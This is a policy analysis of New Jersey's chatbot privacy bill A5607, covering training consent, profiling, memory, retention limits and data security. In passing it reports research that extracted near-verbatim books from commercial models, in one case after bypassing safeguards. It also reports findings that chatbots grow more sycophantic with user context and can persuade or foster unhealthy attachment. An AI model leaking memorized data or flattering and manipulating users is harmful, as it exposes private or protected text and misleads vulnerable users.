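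Later models can reproduce much longer texts. For *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took longer to extract text from and produced only 4 percent.

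A famous novel is a poor comparison for a private chat, because copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web, and models memorize repeated text far more readily. But models can also memorize text that isn't widespread. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some came from only one training document, though a passage could appear several times within it.

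These experiments do not measure how often current chatbots leak their users' conversations. The chance that a given message about a custody dispute will reappear is probably very low, especially after filtering. It is higher for text a user pastes into many chats, such as an email signature or a password. Text is also easier to extract for someone who already knows part of it.

### When a user withdraws consent

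The template does not mention withdrawing consent. If a user consented in March and changed her mind in June, the provider could show that it had her consent before the March training. The provider would find it much harder to defend using her chats in a new round of training in July. A sentence giving users the right to withdraw consent at any time would remove the doubt.

Such a right would not settle what happens to a model that the provider has already trained. Deleting a chat log does not remove its influence from the model, because training has spread that influence across the parameters along with that of many other texts. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, for example, if a user turns training off, the company stops using her chats in future training but does not remove them from training that has begun or from finished models.

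A provider could retrain the model without her conversations, but doing this for each person who withdrew would be very expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The results can be superficial. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning, then again after compressing them by storing their parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before compression and 83 percent after it.

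A practical rule would require the provider to exclude the user's chats from all future training and, if she reported a leak, to block the model from repeating them. This would fall short of full erasure, but a provider could do it. A provider that never had valid consent deserves less leniency. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled its users, to delete the face recognition models it had built with their photos. New Jersey's legislators could authorize a similar remedy for providers that obtained consent through deceptive screens or trained on chats they should have known were a child's.

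### Finding out who is a minor

A provider would be responsible for what it should know about a user's age "based on knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances." For example, it could not ignore a birth date that made the user 14, or an account registered with a school email address for sixth graders. The template does not require the provider to check identity documents or estimate every user's age.

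The hard cases are users who reveal their age only in their conversations. A message that begins "my eighth-grade teacher" is strong evidence of age, but a provider will find it only by analyzing what people write. If the provider does not look, a court would have to decide whether it should have. Looking for such evidence means reading everyone's chats more closely to comply with a privacy rule.

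In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use the service. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can confirm their age, for example by taking a selfie. This avoids asking every user for identification, but it requires monitoring users' behavior, and misclassified adults have to provide more data to correct the error.

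Estimating age from a selfie is not very precise around an 18th birthday either. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On visa photos, the best program had an average error of about three years. Checking identity documents is more accurate but creates a dangerous store of data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor that reviewed age appeals might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

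In opposing an Illinois bill on AI companions, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the "should know" standard "perversely incentivizes more invasive data collection," because a company that fears liability will gather more evidence about its users. In comments on another chatbot bill, NetChoice warned that having to determine users' ages creates new privacy and security risks. It also objected to a separate safety rule, arguing that close monitoring of conversations might deter vulnerable people from seeking support. NetChoice's members have a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but the Discord breach shows that the privacy and security risks are real.

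Supporters can reply that a provider needs to use only the information it already has. Three EPIC lawyers testified for a different New Jersey bill, on the design of online services for children. Their testimony, *New Jersey Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Iorio, Bernstein and Williams, 2026), favored identifying minors without requiring a business to collect more information to estimate their age. The words "fairly implied" fit that approach, but the template does not expressly rule out a duty to investigate. Legislators could add that a provider need not collect new data or search conversations for clues. A rule that counted only what a provider actually knew would reward companies for not looking at obvious signs.

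A provider has an easy way to handle users' ages when training on chat logs. It must ask every adult for consent anyway, so it could ask for the user's age on the same screen and train only on chats from people who say they are adults and whose accounts give no reason to doubt it. Some teenagers would lie, but the provider would have a reasonable defense, and adults who refused training would not have to prove anything.

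Parental consent is more difficult because it is required before the chatbot answers, so a provider can exclude users whose age is in doubt only by refusing to serve them. If the cutoff were 18, a cautious company might demand proof of age from every adult user in New Jersey, including customers using a garden shop's chatbot. If it were 13, far fewer users would be close to the cutoff, and providers would have less reason to check everyone.

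## Limits on profiling users and on drawing on other personal data

A provider that never trained on a conversation, sold it or used it to choose an ad could still study it to work out what kind of person the user is. The model bill has three linked rules about this:

- The profiling rule: a provider may not process a chat log or personal data to profile a user beyond what is necessary to fulfill an express request.
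- The label rule: it may not use a label for the user's personality or behavior, created through profiling, beyond that need.
- The outside-data rule: it may not use personal data other than input data to shape the chatbot's answers, unless this is necessary to fulfill an express request and the user has given affirmative consent.

The official statement that Pizarro reprints gives the label rule and the outside-data rule in almost the same words as the model bill, so A5607 clearly contains both. The statement is less explicit about the profiling rule. One item bans processing chat logs or personal data "under certain circumstances," and the matching clause of the model bill covers minors and training as well as profiling. A5607 very probably contains the profiling rule too, since Giella lists profiling among the uses the bill would restrict and EPIC mentions limits on "extensive harmful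 profiling."

### Requests, consent and labels

Winters and colleagues define profiling as processing data to "detect and classify or designate personality and behavioral characteristics of an individual." If a user describes her weekend and asks whether she is an introvert, the provider may profile her at her request. A provider would break the rule if it quietly sorted users into introverts and extroverts to decide how talkative its chatbot should be.

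Consent alone would not help that provider, because the profiling and label rules make an exception only for a user's request. A user who clicks "Yes" to "May we learn your personality to improve your experience?" has accepted the company's proposal but has hardly made a request. Turning on a switch marked "Adapt to my personality," which is off by default and which she has to find herself, is closer to a request, though a court could decide either way.

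The label rule is also ambiguous, though moving a few words would fix it. It forbids using any label "created through profiling beyond what is necessary" for a request, and "beyond" could limit either the use of the label or the profiling that created it. Suppose a user asks whether she is an introvert, the provider tells her she is, and a month later it uses that label to make its chatbot act like a shy friend. The provider has broken the rule if "beyond" limits the use, but if it limits the profiling, the provider may reuse the label because it was made lawfully. The first reading fits the drafters' purpose better, since the second would let a provider turn one personality quiz into a permanent profile.

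The template also does not define "necessary." A chatbot needs to know a user's town to tell her whether it will rain this afternoon, so the provider could use the location of her internet connection if she had consented. Her age might improve an answer about exercise, but the chatbot could answer without it. A strict court would call only the location necessary. If the user types "Trenton," the town becomes input data and the question of necessity does not arise.

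### The exception for user safety

Under the model bill, profiling does not include processing chat logs "for purposes of user safety" or to otherwise comply with the bill. Without this exception, a provider could hardly look for users who were becoming suicidal, because they would not have asked it to. A5607 very likely has the same exception, though the official statement does not mention it.

The exception is too narrow in two ways. It covers only chat logs, so it would not clearly allow a safety team to profile users by how long they stay online or how often they log in at 3 a.m. It also applies only to the rule on profiling, not the rule on outside data. If a user in distress has not said where he is, a chatbot would need his affirmative consent before using his location to pick the right crisis line, which he might not have asked for.

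In another respect, the exception is too wide. Processing for safety does not count as profiling, so a label it produces was not "created through profiling," and the label rule, read literally, does not restrict how the provider uses that label. A provider could identify its loneliest users to protect them and then use the list to sell them a more affectionate chatbot. A court might treat the sales campaign as new profiling for a different purpose, but legislators could close the gap more reliably by stating that a provider may use safety labels only for safety.

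### Memory of earlier chats

A language model does not itself retain conversations. *A view from DC we need to talk about chatbot privacy*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes such models as "stateless", meaning that each answer starts afresh from the text the model receives. Companies create memory by storing old messages or notes and adding them to that text.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance Personality vs. Personalization* (2025) quotes Meta's description of how its assistant remembers details about users. A user can tell Meta AI to remember a detail, such as a love of travel. The assistant can also pick up details without being asked. If it suggests an omelette and the user replies that she is a vegan, it can use that fact in later recipes.

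The outside-data rule seems to allow this. The definition of input data sets no time limit, so what she typed in March still counts as input data in June. The definition also refers to "a chatbot" rather than "the chatbot," so a company could argue that it may carry her messages from one of its chatbots to another.

The rule is different for information the chatbot infers about a user. To use a guess that she has a small child, for example, the provider would need both an express request and her consent.

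Once the provider stores the chatbot's earlier answers under the user's account, they are normally personal data but not input data. The model is stateless, so it has to process them again whenever she sends a follow-up question. Read literally, the rule would require affirmative consent for an ordinary conversation of more than one turn. No sensible regulator would enforce it that way, but legislators could prevent the problem by exempting the user's chat log instead of only her input data.

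The profiling rule also makes it unclear whether an assistant may remember that a user is vegan, since the bill doesn't define "behavioral characteristics" and a diet is a kind of behavior. If the user says "remember that I'm vegan," she has made an express request. If the assistant saves the fact automatically, the provider has to argue either that a diet is not a behavioral characteristic or that recording it was necessary to answer her question about breakfast. Another New Jersey bill, *NJ A4732*, deals with memory directly by defining an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction.

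### A tone adjusted to the user's mood

If a student writes that he has failed an exam and cannot stop crying, and the chatbot answers more gently than usual, the outside-data rule does not apply because his message is input data. His voice would also be input data if he spoke to the chatbot, since the definition includes audio.

Answering a sad student gently probably isn't profiling either. Sadness on one afternoon is not a personality trait, and a model can respond to it without classifying the student. The argument that the provider is profiling him is stronger if separate software tags each message as "calm," "angry" or "distressed." It is strongest if the provider stores the note "anxious person" and uses it a month later when he asks for help with a cover letter, because the note describes his personality and isn't needed to help with the letter.

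The model bill's June revision, which A5607 does not seem to follow, would change this result. Winters and colleagues replaced "personality and behavioral characteristics" with "emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities" and added the word "infer." The new definition is narrower for diets and writing habits but wider for moods, because inferring an emotional characteristic now meets it even if nobody assigns a label. A provider could still argue that the student's message was an implied request for comfort, but the rule requires an express request.

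### A hidden score for emotional dependence

Suppose a provider secretly scores each user from 0 to 100 on how much they depend on its chatbot. If it uses the score to suggest breaks or to make the chatbot encourage contact with friends, the safety exception applies. If it creates the score to decide who should get a message saying "I missed you today," the bill would forbid it as profiling that the user did not request. This is the clearest violation among the cases considered here and the closest to what the drafters had in mind.

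Such scores are technically possible. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues used automated classifiers to find emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment.

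A regulator would struggle to tell a protective score from an exploitative one, because the calculation could be identical. It would need to look at how the provider used the score, such as which team received it and whether high scores led to fewer or more notifications. The June revision gives examples of emotional dependence, including distress at the thought of losing access and signs that a user is replacing human relationships with the chatbot. New Jersey could use that definition in its safety exception, so that a provider would have to show what danger it was measuring.

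### An agent that reads email

Personal agents depend on outside data much more than ordinary chatbots do. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a prompt. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

If a user tells her Dot to find the dentist's last email and move the appointment, she has made an express request, and reading that email is necessary to fulfill it. If the email is outside data, she must also give affirmative consent. OpenAI could get this consent once, on a separate screen when she connects the account, because the template allows consent to a continuing "practice" as well as to a single act.

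OpenAI might argue that it doesn't need this consent because she "provided" her inbox's contents by connecting it, which makes them all input data. The definition's examples of text, photos and files seem to mean things a user hands over one at a time. An inbox holds thousands of messages that other people wrote and that she may never have opened, so the argument looks weak, but the wording doesn't exclude it. Either way, the people who wrote to her have no say, because the rule requires only the user's consent.

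The rule would have the most effect when an agent acts without being asked. A Dot that detects a canceled flight in the inbox and drafts a new booking is useful because the user didn't have to request it. A standing instruction such as "watch for changes to my travel plans" should count as an express request. "Help me stay organized" is much vaguer, and a provider that relied on it to read medical letters would be taking a risk. The rule also covers only data that informs "outputs." A draft email is an output, but a purchase that the agent completes silently might not be.

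Meta's Muse, a competing agent, would raise the same issues. If Muse used someone's Instagram likes to suggest a restaurant, the likes would be outside data, and using them would probably fail the necessity test unless the user had asked for a suggestion based on them.

### How well language models infer traits

A provider could learn a great deal about the lives of users who reveal little on purpose, which is part of the case for these rules. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues collected the comments of 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and had people label eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. When GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, inferred these attributes from the comments, its first guess was right in about 85 percent of cases. It often relied on incidental details. For example, someone who complains about waiting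 for a "hook turn," an unusual traffic maneuver, may well live in Melbourne.

That figure overstates what the model could do with an average user, because the researchers tested it only on attributes that a human reader had inferred with some confidence. But newer models are more capable, and a long chat log usually contains more personal detail than a set of public comments.

Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had volunteers talk to a GPT-4 chatbot, then compared the model's estimates of five standard personality traits with the volunteers' questionnaires. When the chatbot steered the conversation toward revealing topics, the average correlation was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When it aimed for a more natural conversation, the correlation was 0.22, so the estimates accounted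 for about 5 percent of the differences between people.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found similarly weak results with 555 recorded interviews. The best correlation any of three models achieved was 0.27, and the models tended to rate people as moderate or high on every trait. Both studies measured accuracy against questionnaires, in which people do not always describe themselves accurately. They also used single conversations, whereas a provider may have two years of conversations.

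Models are good at guessing where someone lives or what they earn, but the profiling rule might not cover such facts because they are not obviously "personality and behavioral characteristics." The outside-data rule would cover them, since an inference is personal data that the user did not provide, but it restricts only the use of that inference in answers. A weak personality estimate can still do harm. A provider that wrongly labels a user as impulsive may treat her that way for months, and the template gives her no right to correct the label.

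### Whether personalization increases persuasion or attachment

The drafters want these limits to prevent manipulation. Bouffard (2026), in *Testimony of Fairplay in Support of Maryland Chatbot Legislation*, says that limits on profiling target the ways chatbots "instigate unhealthy emotional attachment." He describes two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, who killed themselves after long and intimate exchanges with chatbots. EPIC (2026) told a Maryland committee that providers use information about mental health, addiction and family problems to develop manipulative chatbots. It cited no source, and its example, a diet ad shown to a teenager with disordered eating, concerns advertising rather than chatbot development.

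Profiling may not have caused the deaths that Bouffard describes. A chatbot can encourage a lonely teenager to withdraw from his family by responding to his messages in the current conversation, without any stored label or outside data.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether personal data makes chatbots more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human.

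*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much smaller effect. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization changed opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. For political arguments, the larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a provider could build a very persuasive chatbot without knowing anything about its users. Neither study tested a chatbot that had talked with the same person for months.

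Memory may also influence people by making a chatbot more inclined to agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), by Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues, compared models' answers with and without context from two weeks of real conversations by 38 people. Condensed profiles of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45 percent increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small, and the study did not measure harm to the participants.

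There is less evidence on attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The researchers randomly varied the topics and whether the chatbot used voice or text, but not how much information it had about the user. An experiment that switched memory on for some users and off for others would test the drafters' claim more directly.

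### The objection that useful features would suffer

Industry groups argue that such rules would affect harmless features. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, warned that two federal bills on children's online safety could restrict "routine personalization" on many services. NetChoice objected that a Hawaii chatbot bill's limit on profiling to increase engagement had no meaningful connection to the bill's safety goals. That objection is weak where engagement is the danger, as it is for a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot, but it is stronger against A5607, which limits all kinds of profiling.

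The trade groups that opposed Maryland's HB 1250, which EPIC (2026) says is based on the People-First template, focused on other points. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill defined profiling differently from the state's privacy law. In *Opposition to Maryland HB 1250*, Lestock (2026) asked legislators on behalf of the wireless industry to regulate chatbots that simulate emotion or companionship, but not customer service tools or productivity assistants. But one product can fall into both categories. Bouffard points out that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for help with his homework.

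The drafters address this largely through the template itself, which lets a user who wants personalization ask for it. Winters and colleagues write that the bill does not outlaw chatbots, and its limits on personal data are aimed at companion-like behavior. A user could still have her chatbot imitate her writing style, plan meals around her diet or search her inbox. But she would lose the features that adapt to her without being asked, which many people value because they don't want to write instructions.

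The June revision partly meets the objection, because a note that someone likes short answers would no longer risk counting as profiling. The drafting groups have not adopted that approach everywhere, and a federal draft dated July 9, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), still refers to a user's "personality or behavioral characteristic." New Jersey's legislators could keep that broader wording but let users consent to the storage of ordinary preferences, while requiring a specific request for labels that describe a user's emotions or weaknesses.

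## The two-year limit on keeping chat logs, and users' access to them

A5607 would limit how long a provider may keep a conversation, in addition to restricting its use in advertising, training and profiling. According to the official statement that Pizarro reprints, the bill would forbid a provider to keep a user's chat log for more than two years "unless required by law." Deletion protects users in a way that a promise of good behavior can't, because a thief, a lawyer or a future owner of the company can get hold only of conversations that still exist.

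The January template by Winters and colleagues allowed chat logs to be kept for ten years. They cut this to five in June, and their introduction to the new version does not explain why. Neither the official statement nor Giella gives a reason for New Jersey's two years. Two years is also the state's usual time limit for personal injury lawsuits, but that may be a coincidence, and the two periods match poorly because they start at different times.

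### When the two years begin

Suppose A5607 is in force and a user sends a chatbot a single message on March 10, 2027, with a photo of a mole on her arm, asking whether it looks dangerous. The provider receives the photo and produces an answer that day, so it would have to delete both by March 10, 2029.

The two-year limit is harder to apply to conversations, because people return to them. Suppose she comes back to the same thread in March 2028 with a new photo, and again on March 10, 2030, after a biopsy. The template does not define when the two years start, and three starting points are possible.

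| The two years run from | What happens to the conversation |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | The 2027 messages go in March 2029, the 2028 messages in March 2030 and the last ones in March 2032 |
| The first message | The whole thread goes in March 2029, and she has to start a new one in 2030 |
| The latest message | Everything stays until March 2032, including the photo from 2027 |

The definition of a chat log favors the first reading, since a single message counts as a chat log. Under that reading, the thread would lose its earliest messages while she was still using it, and in 2030 the chatbot could not compare the biopsy result with the original photo.

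Counting the two years from a thread's latest message would keep the thread whole, but it would make the limit easy to avoid. Some people talk to a companion chatbot in a single thread for years, and none of it would expire while they kept talking. The chatbot's own messages are part of the log, so a provider could extend the period by having the chatbot send a message such as "How is your arm?" every few months.

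A provider might also try to restart the two-year period by copying a chat log. A chat log includes any "record" of a message, and a copy made in 2028 is arguably a new record. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because it would let providers keep logs indefinitely. If a user pastes an old message into a new chat, however, she has provided it again, and a new two-year period would begin.

### Backups, summaries and trained models

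The template has no exception for backups, the spare copies companies make in case a system fails, and a backup of a message is a record of it. A company that overwrites its backups every 60 days would therefore have to erase each message from its main systems after about 22 months, so that the last backup copy is gone within two years.

A summary of a conversation is probably also a record, since it preserves what the user said in fewer words. The retention rule would cover some of the notes in a chatbot's memory but perhaps not others. If the note "user is vegetarian" recorded something the user said, the provider would have to delete it after two years unless she mentioned it again. If the chatbot had only guessed it, the rule might not apply, and the provider could keep the note forever. Applying the limit to anything derived from a chat log would remove this inconsistency.

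The two-year limit also applies to conversations a company has collected for training, even when users have consented to the training. A provider could train on a conversation in its first two years but could not keep it for a model it planned to build in the third year. Whether the limit covers de-identified copies is unsettled, because it is unclear whether an anonymous transcript is still "a user's" chat log.

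The trained model itself is much less likely to count as a chat log, because nobody can open it and find a particular message. A user might have a better argument if she could make the model repeat her message word for word, since it would then contain something close to a copy. But requiring companies to discard every model two years after collecting its training data would be drastic, and the template's drafters would surely have stated that requirement if they had intended it.

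### Users who want to keep a conversation

Some users want to keep their chats for more than two years. For example, a novelist might work out a plot with a chatbot over three years, or a man with a chronic illness might use one as a symptom diary. The template does not let a provider keep a log longer, even if the user asks and gives affirmative consent. These users would have to download their conversations and store them elsewhere. They could later upload the files to the chatbot, which would start a new two-year period for that copy.

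The provider would not have to warn users before deleting their chat logs. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its earliest users had almost four years of history when the sponsors introduced A5607. If the limit applied to existing logs, companies would have to delete about half of that history as soon as the law took effect. A transition period and a notice to users would prevent much of the loss.

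The wording could also cover files that nobody thinks of as chat logs. If a user asks Google's Gemini to draft a wedding speech and saves it in Google Docs, Google is a chatbot provider holding a record of a chatbot's answer. Deleting the speech from her documents two years later would be absurd, and a judge would probably treat it as her own file. The same problem arises with email drafts and computer code that a chatbot has written, whenever one company supplies both the chatbot and the storage.

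The simplest remedy is to let users mark conversations to keep and have the provider delete the rest on schedule. The main risk is that the provider would press users to mark everything, but the template's standard for affirmative consent already deals with that kind of pressure.

### How long companies keep chats

In 2025, the four largest consumer chatbot companies all had terms that let them keep at least some conversations for more than two years. The table covers ordinary consumer accounts under those terms, which the companies often revise.

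| Company | Retention under its 2025 terms | Longer than two years? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days in most cases | Yes, for any chat the user leaves in place |
| Anthropic | Keeps saved chats until the user deletes them; may keep data from users who allow training for up to five years in de-identified form | Yes, for both |
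| Google | Deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion; keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years | Not by default, but yes for the longer settings and for reviewed chats |
| Meta | Sets no fixed period for conversations with Meta AI; users can delete them | Yes |

Google would have the least to change, since it could drop its longer retention settings and keep reviewed chats for less time. OpenAI and Meta would need to introduce automatic deletion for users who have never asked for it and may expect their old chats to remain available.

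Anthropic's rules for safety reviews would raise a smaller issue. If a conversation is flagged for breaking its usage policy, the company's 2025 terms let it keep the conversation for up to two years, which matches the bill's limit, but they let it keep the safety scores its software gives that conversation for up to seven years. It is debatable whether a score is a "record" of the conversation, since it doesn't copy what anyone wrote, and a company that wants to recognize repeat offenders has a decent reason to keep it.

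All four companies let users delete chats sooner. The template does not give users this right, so a user who wanted to delete a conversation after a week would have to rely on the company's own settings or on another law.

### Retention that the law requires

The template's exception covers retention that is "necessary to comply with this Act or otherwise required by law." For example, New Jersey generally requires doctors to keep treatment records for seven years after the last entry. If a clinic's chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and the answers become part of the treatment record, the clinic would keep those answers for that long.

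Court orders can also impose such duties, but less predictably. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by erasing chats that users had deleted, partly because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

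On May 13, 2025, Judge Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the free service, the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and university versions of ChatGPT, or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

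OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. It went back to removing deleted chats within 30 days, but still had to hold what it had already saved under the order, which it described as limited data from April to September 2025. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a separate sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

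If a user deleted a chat on June 1, 2025, the first order required OpenAI to keep it well past the usual 30 days, even though the user had no part in the lawsuit. A5607 would not have prevented this, because its exception for requirements of law would cover a federal court order, and a state could not override the order anyway. The two-year limit would have mattered only for older logs that OpenAI deleted before it had a duty to keep them for the case.

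The template adds no limits on how a provider may use logs that it keeps only because a law or court order requires it. The bans on sale and targeted advertising would still apply, but if the user had once consented to training, a provider might train on a five-year-old log that it would have had to delete if nobody had sued. Judge Wang's order to set the data apart suggests a better rule, under which a provider could use such logs only for the purpose that requires it to keep them. The template also sets no deadline for deleting an old log once an order ends.

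### Old conversations as evidence

Even under strict liability, an injured user would have to prove that the chatbot caused her injury, and the best evidence is usually the conversation. Deleting it would normally hurt the user more than the provider, because she has the burden of proof, but the provider would also be unable to disprove a false claim.

In New Jersey, a person generally has two years from an injury to sue over it. The period can start later if they could not reasonably have known they had a claim. For an injured child, it generally starts at 18, so the child can sue until turning 20. The next table applies these rules to three people who each received dangerous advice from a chatbot on March 10, 2027.

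| Injured person | Time limit for suing | Provider deletes the advice by |
|---|---|---|
| An adult injured the same day | March 10, 2029 | March 10, 2029 |
| An adult injured on September 10, 2028, after months of following the advice | September 10, 2030 | March 10, 2029 |
| A boy injured the same day, his 12th birthday | March 10, 2035 | March 10, 2029 |

Even the first adult could lose the evidence if he sued on the last day allowed, because the provider might not hear of the case until after it had deleted the log. The boy could lose it six years before his time to sue ran out. The template's original ten-year period would have preserved the log for him, but its revised five-year period would not. New Jersey's sponsors have therefore strengthened privacy but somewhat weakened the liability rules in the same bill, especially for children, whom the template otherwise takes special care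 to protect.

The duty to preserve evidence closes part of this gap. New Jersey courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once it knows that a lawsuit is pending or likely. If the company then destroys the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case. A state court rule generally protects a company from sanctions for electronic records lost through routine, good-faith deletion. If a user wrote to a provider in 2028 that its chatbot had injured her and that she intended to sue, the provider would normally have to keep her log. The duty would not help a user who had not yet connected her injury with the chatbot, because she would not think to write.

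A provider facing strict liability, with hundreds of millions of users, could try to stretch this duty by claiming that it expects lawsuits about almost anything and must keep every log for its defense. The word "required" should defeat that claim, since a general fear of being sued doesn't create a duty to preserve a particular conversation. Providers are perhaps more likely to delete logs early. The bill sets a maximum period but, on the most natural reading, no minimum, so a company worried about liability could delete every chat after a day if it had no reason to expect a suit. By contrast, the UNC School of Government reports that a North Carolina bill would require certain platforms to store chatbot conversations without sensitive personal information for at least 60 days.

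Safety monitoring is another reason to keep logs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that companies may have to analyze conversations, and perhaps keep sensitive mental health information, to comply with a California law that requires them to respond to suicidal users. A5607's monthly risk assessments would give companies a similar reason to keep logs. The assessments could justify keeping a dangerous conversation while a company investigates it, but companies would rarely need three-year-old chats to assess how a chatbot behaves this month.

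A workable compromise would keep the two-year limit for most logs but allow longer storage of conversations that a user, a parent or the provider's safety team has linked to a serious injury. The provider would block its other staff and systems from accessing those logs until the deadline for suing had passed. Keeping every child's logs until the child turned 20 would preserve more evidence, but it would also create a large archive of what children had said in confidence.

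### Downloading a chat log

Users could protect themselves by making their own copies. Winters and colleagues give users the right to access their chat logs "at any time," in a downloadable form that both people and machines can read. A compressed folder with a readable document, their uploaded photos and a structured data file would meet this requirement, but a long web page that they could only scroll through would not. Users could give the data file to a competing chatbot. The provider could not charge them for the copy or give them worse service for requesting it.

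OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already offer some way to export data, so the duty would be a bigger change for small providers. The garden-supply shop would have to get transcripts from its software firm in a usable format. It would also have to check who was asking, since many of its customers chat without an account and a stranger who knows a customer's name should not be able to get her conversation. The shop could send a code to the email address on the order, but the template has no rule on checking identity.

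The right of access covers only a user's "own" chat logs, but when people share an account, the provider can't easily tell who typed a message. If a married couple uses one login and the wife has asked the chatbot about divorce, her husband could download that conversation.

The official statement on A5607 words the duty differently from the template. A provider would have to "retain in a portable and readily-usable format" any of the user's chat logs and make them available for download. This could mean that any logs a provider keeps must be in a usable format, or that it must keep every log. The second reading would outlaw the temporary chats that several companies offer to people who want no lasting record. It would also undermine the two-year limit, since a provider could say that the bill required it to keep the logs indefinitely. The first reading is far more sensible, and adding the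 words "that it has retained" would make that meaning explicit.

The access right would cover chat logs but not everything a provider knows about a user, so a label such as "anxious person" might stay hidden. In June, Winters and colleagues extended the right to cover personal data, which would include such labels, but the statement on A5607 mentions only chat logs.

The right also does not clearly extend to a dead user's family. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his death. In August 2025, the son of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT and said the company had refused to hand over the full record. Under the template, only a user has the right to a log, and neither Adams nor her estate was the user. Families could still seek the conversations through a lawsuit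 if the logs had not yet been deleted.

### Data security

A provider would need a security program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards in proportion to the amount and kind of data it holds. Administrative safeguards include deciding which employees may read chats. Encryption is a technical safeguard, and a locked server room is a physical one. The garden shop might meet the standard with strong passwords, two-step logins, prompt deletion and a reputable software firm. A companion chatbot provider that stored millions of sexual or suicidal conversations would need much more, such as a permanent security team and hired testers who regularly try to break into its systems.

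The template also requires providers to write down the program and publish it on their websites, a detail missing from the official statement. Customers and journalists could then compare a company's promises with its conduct. But a full description could help attackers, so it would be wiser to require a public outline and let the Attorney General see the rest.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys to the company's systems and users' chat history in readable text. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had copied the data.

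Leaving such a database open would violate almost any reading of "proportionate" safeguards. The two-year limit would not have protected the users, because the exposed entries went back only about three weeks, to January 6 of that year. Retention limits reduce the damage from a breach when a company would otherwise have a large archive of old logs, but security has to protect everything newer. Downloads add another risk, because someone who breaks into an account could take two years of conversations in one file. A provider could reasonably ask for the password again or warn the user before releasing the file.

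### Government access

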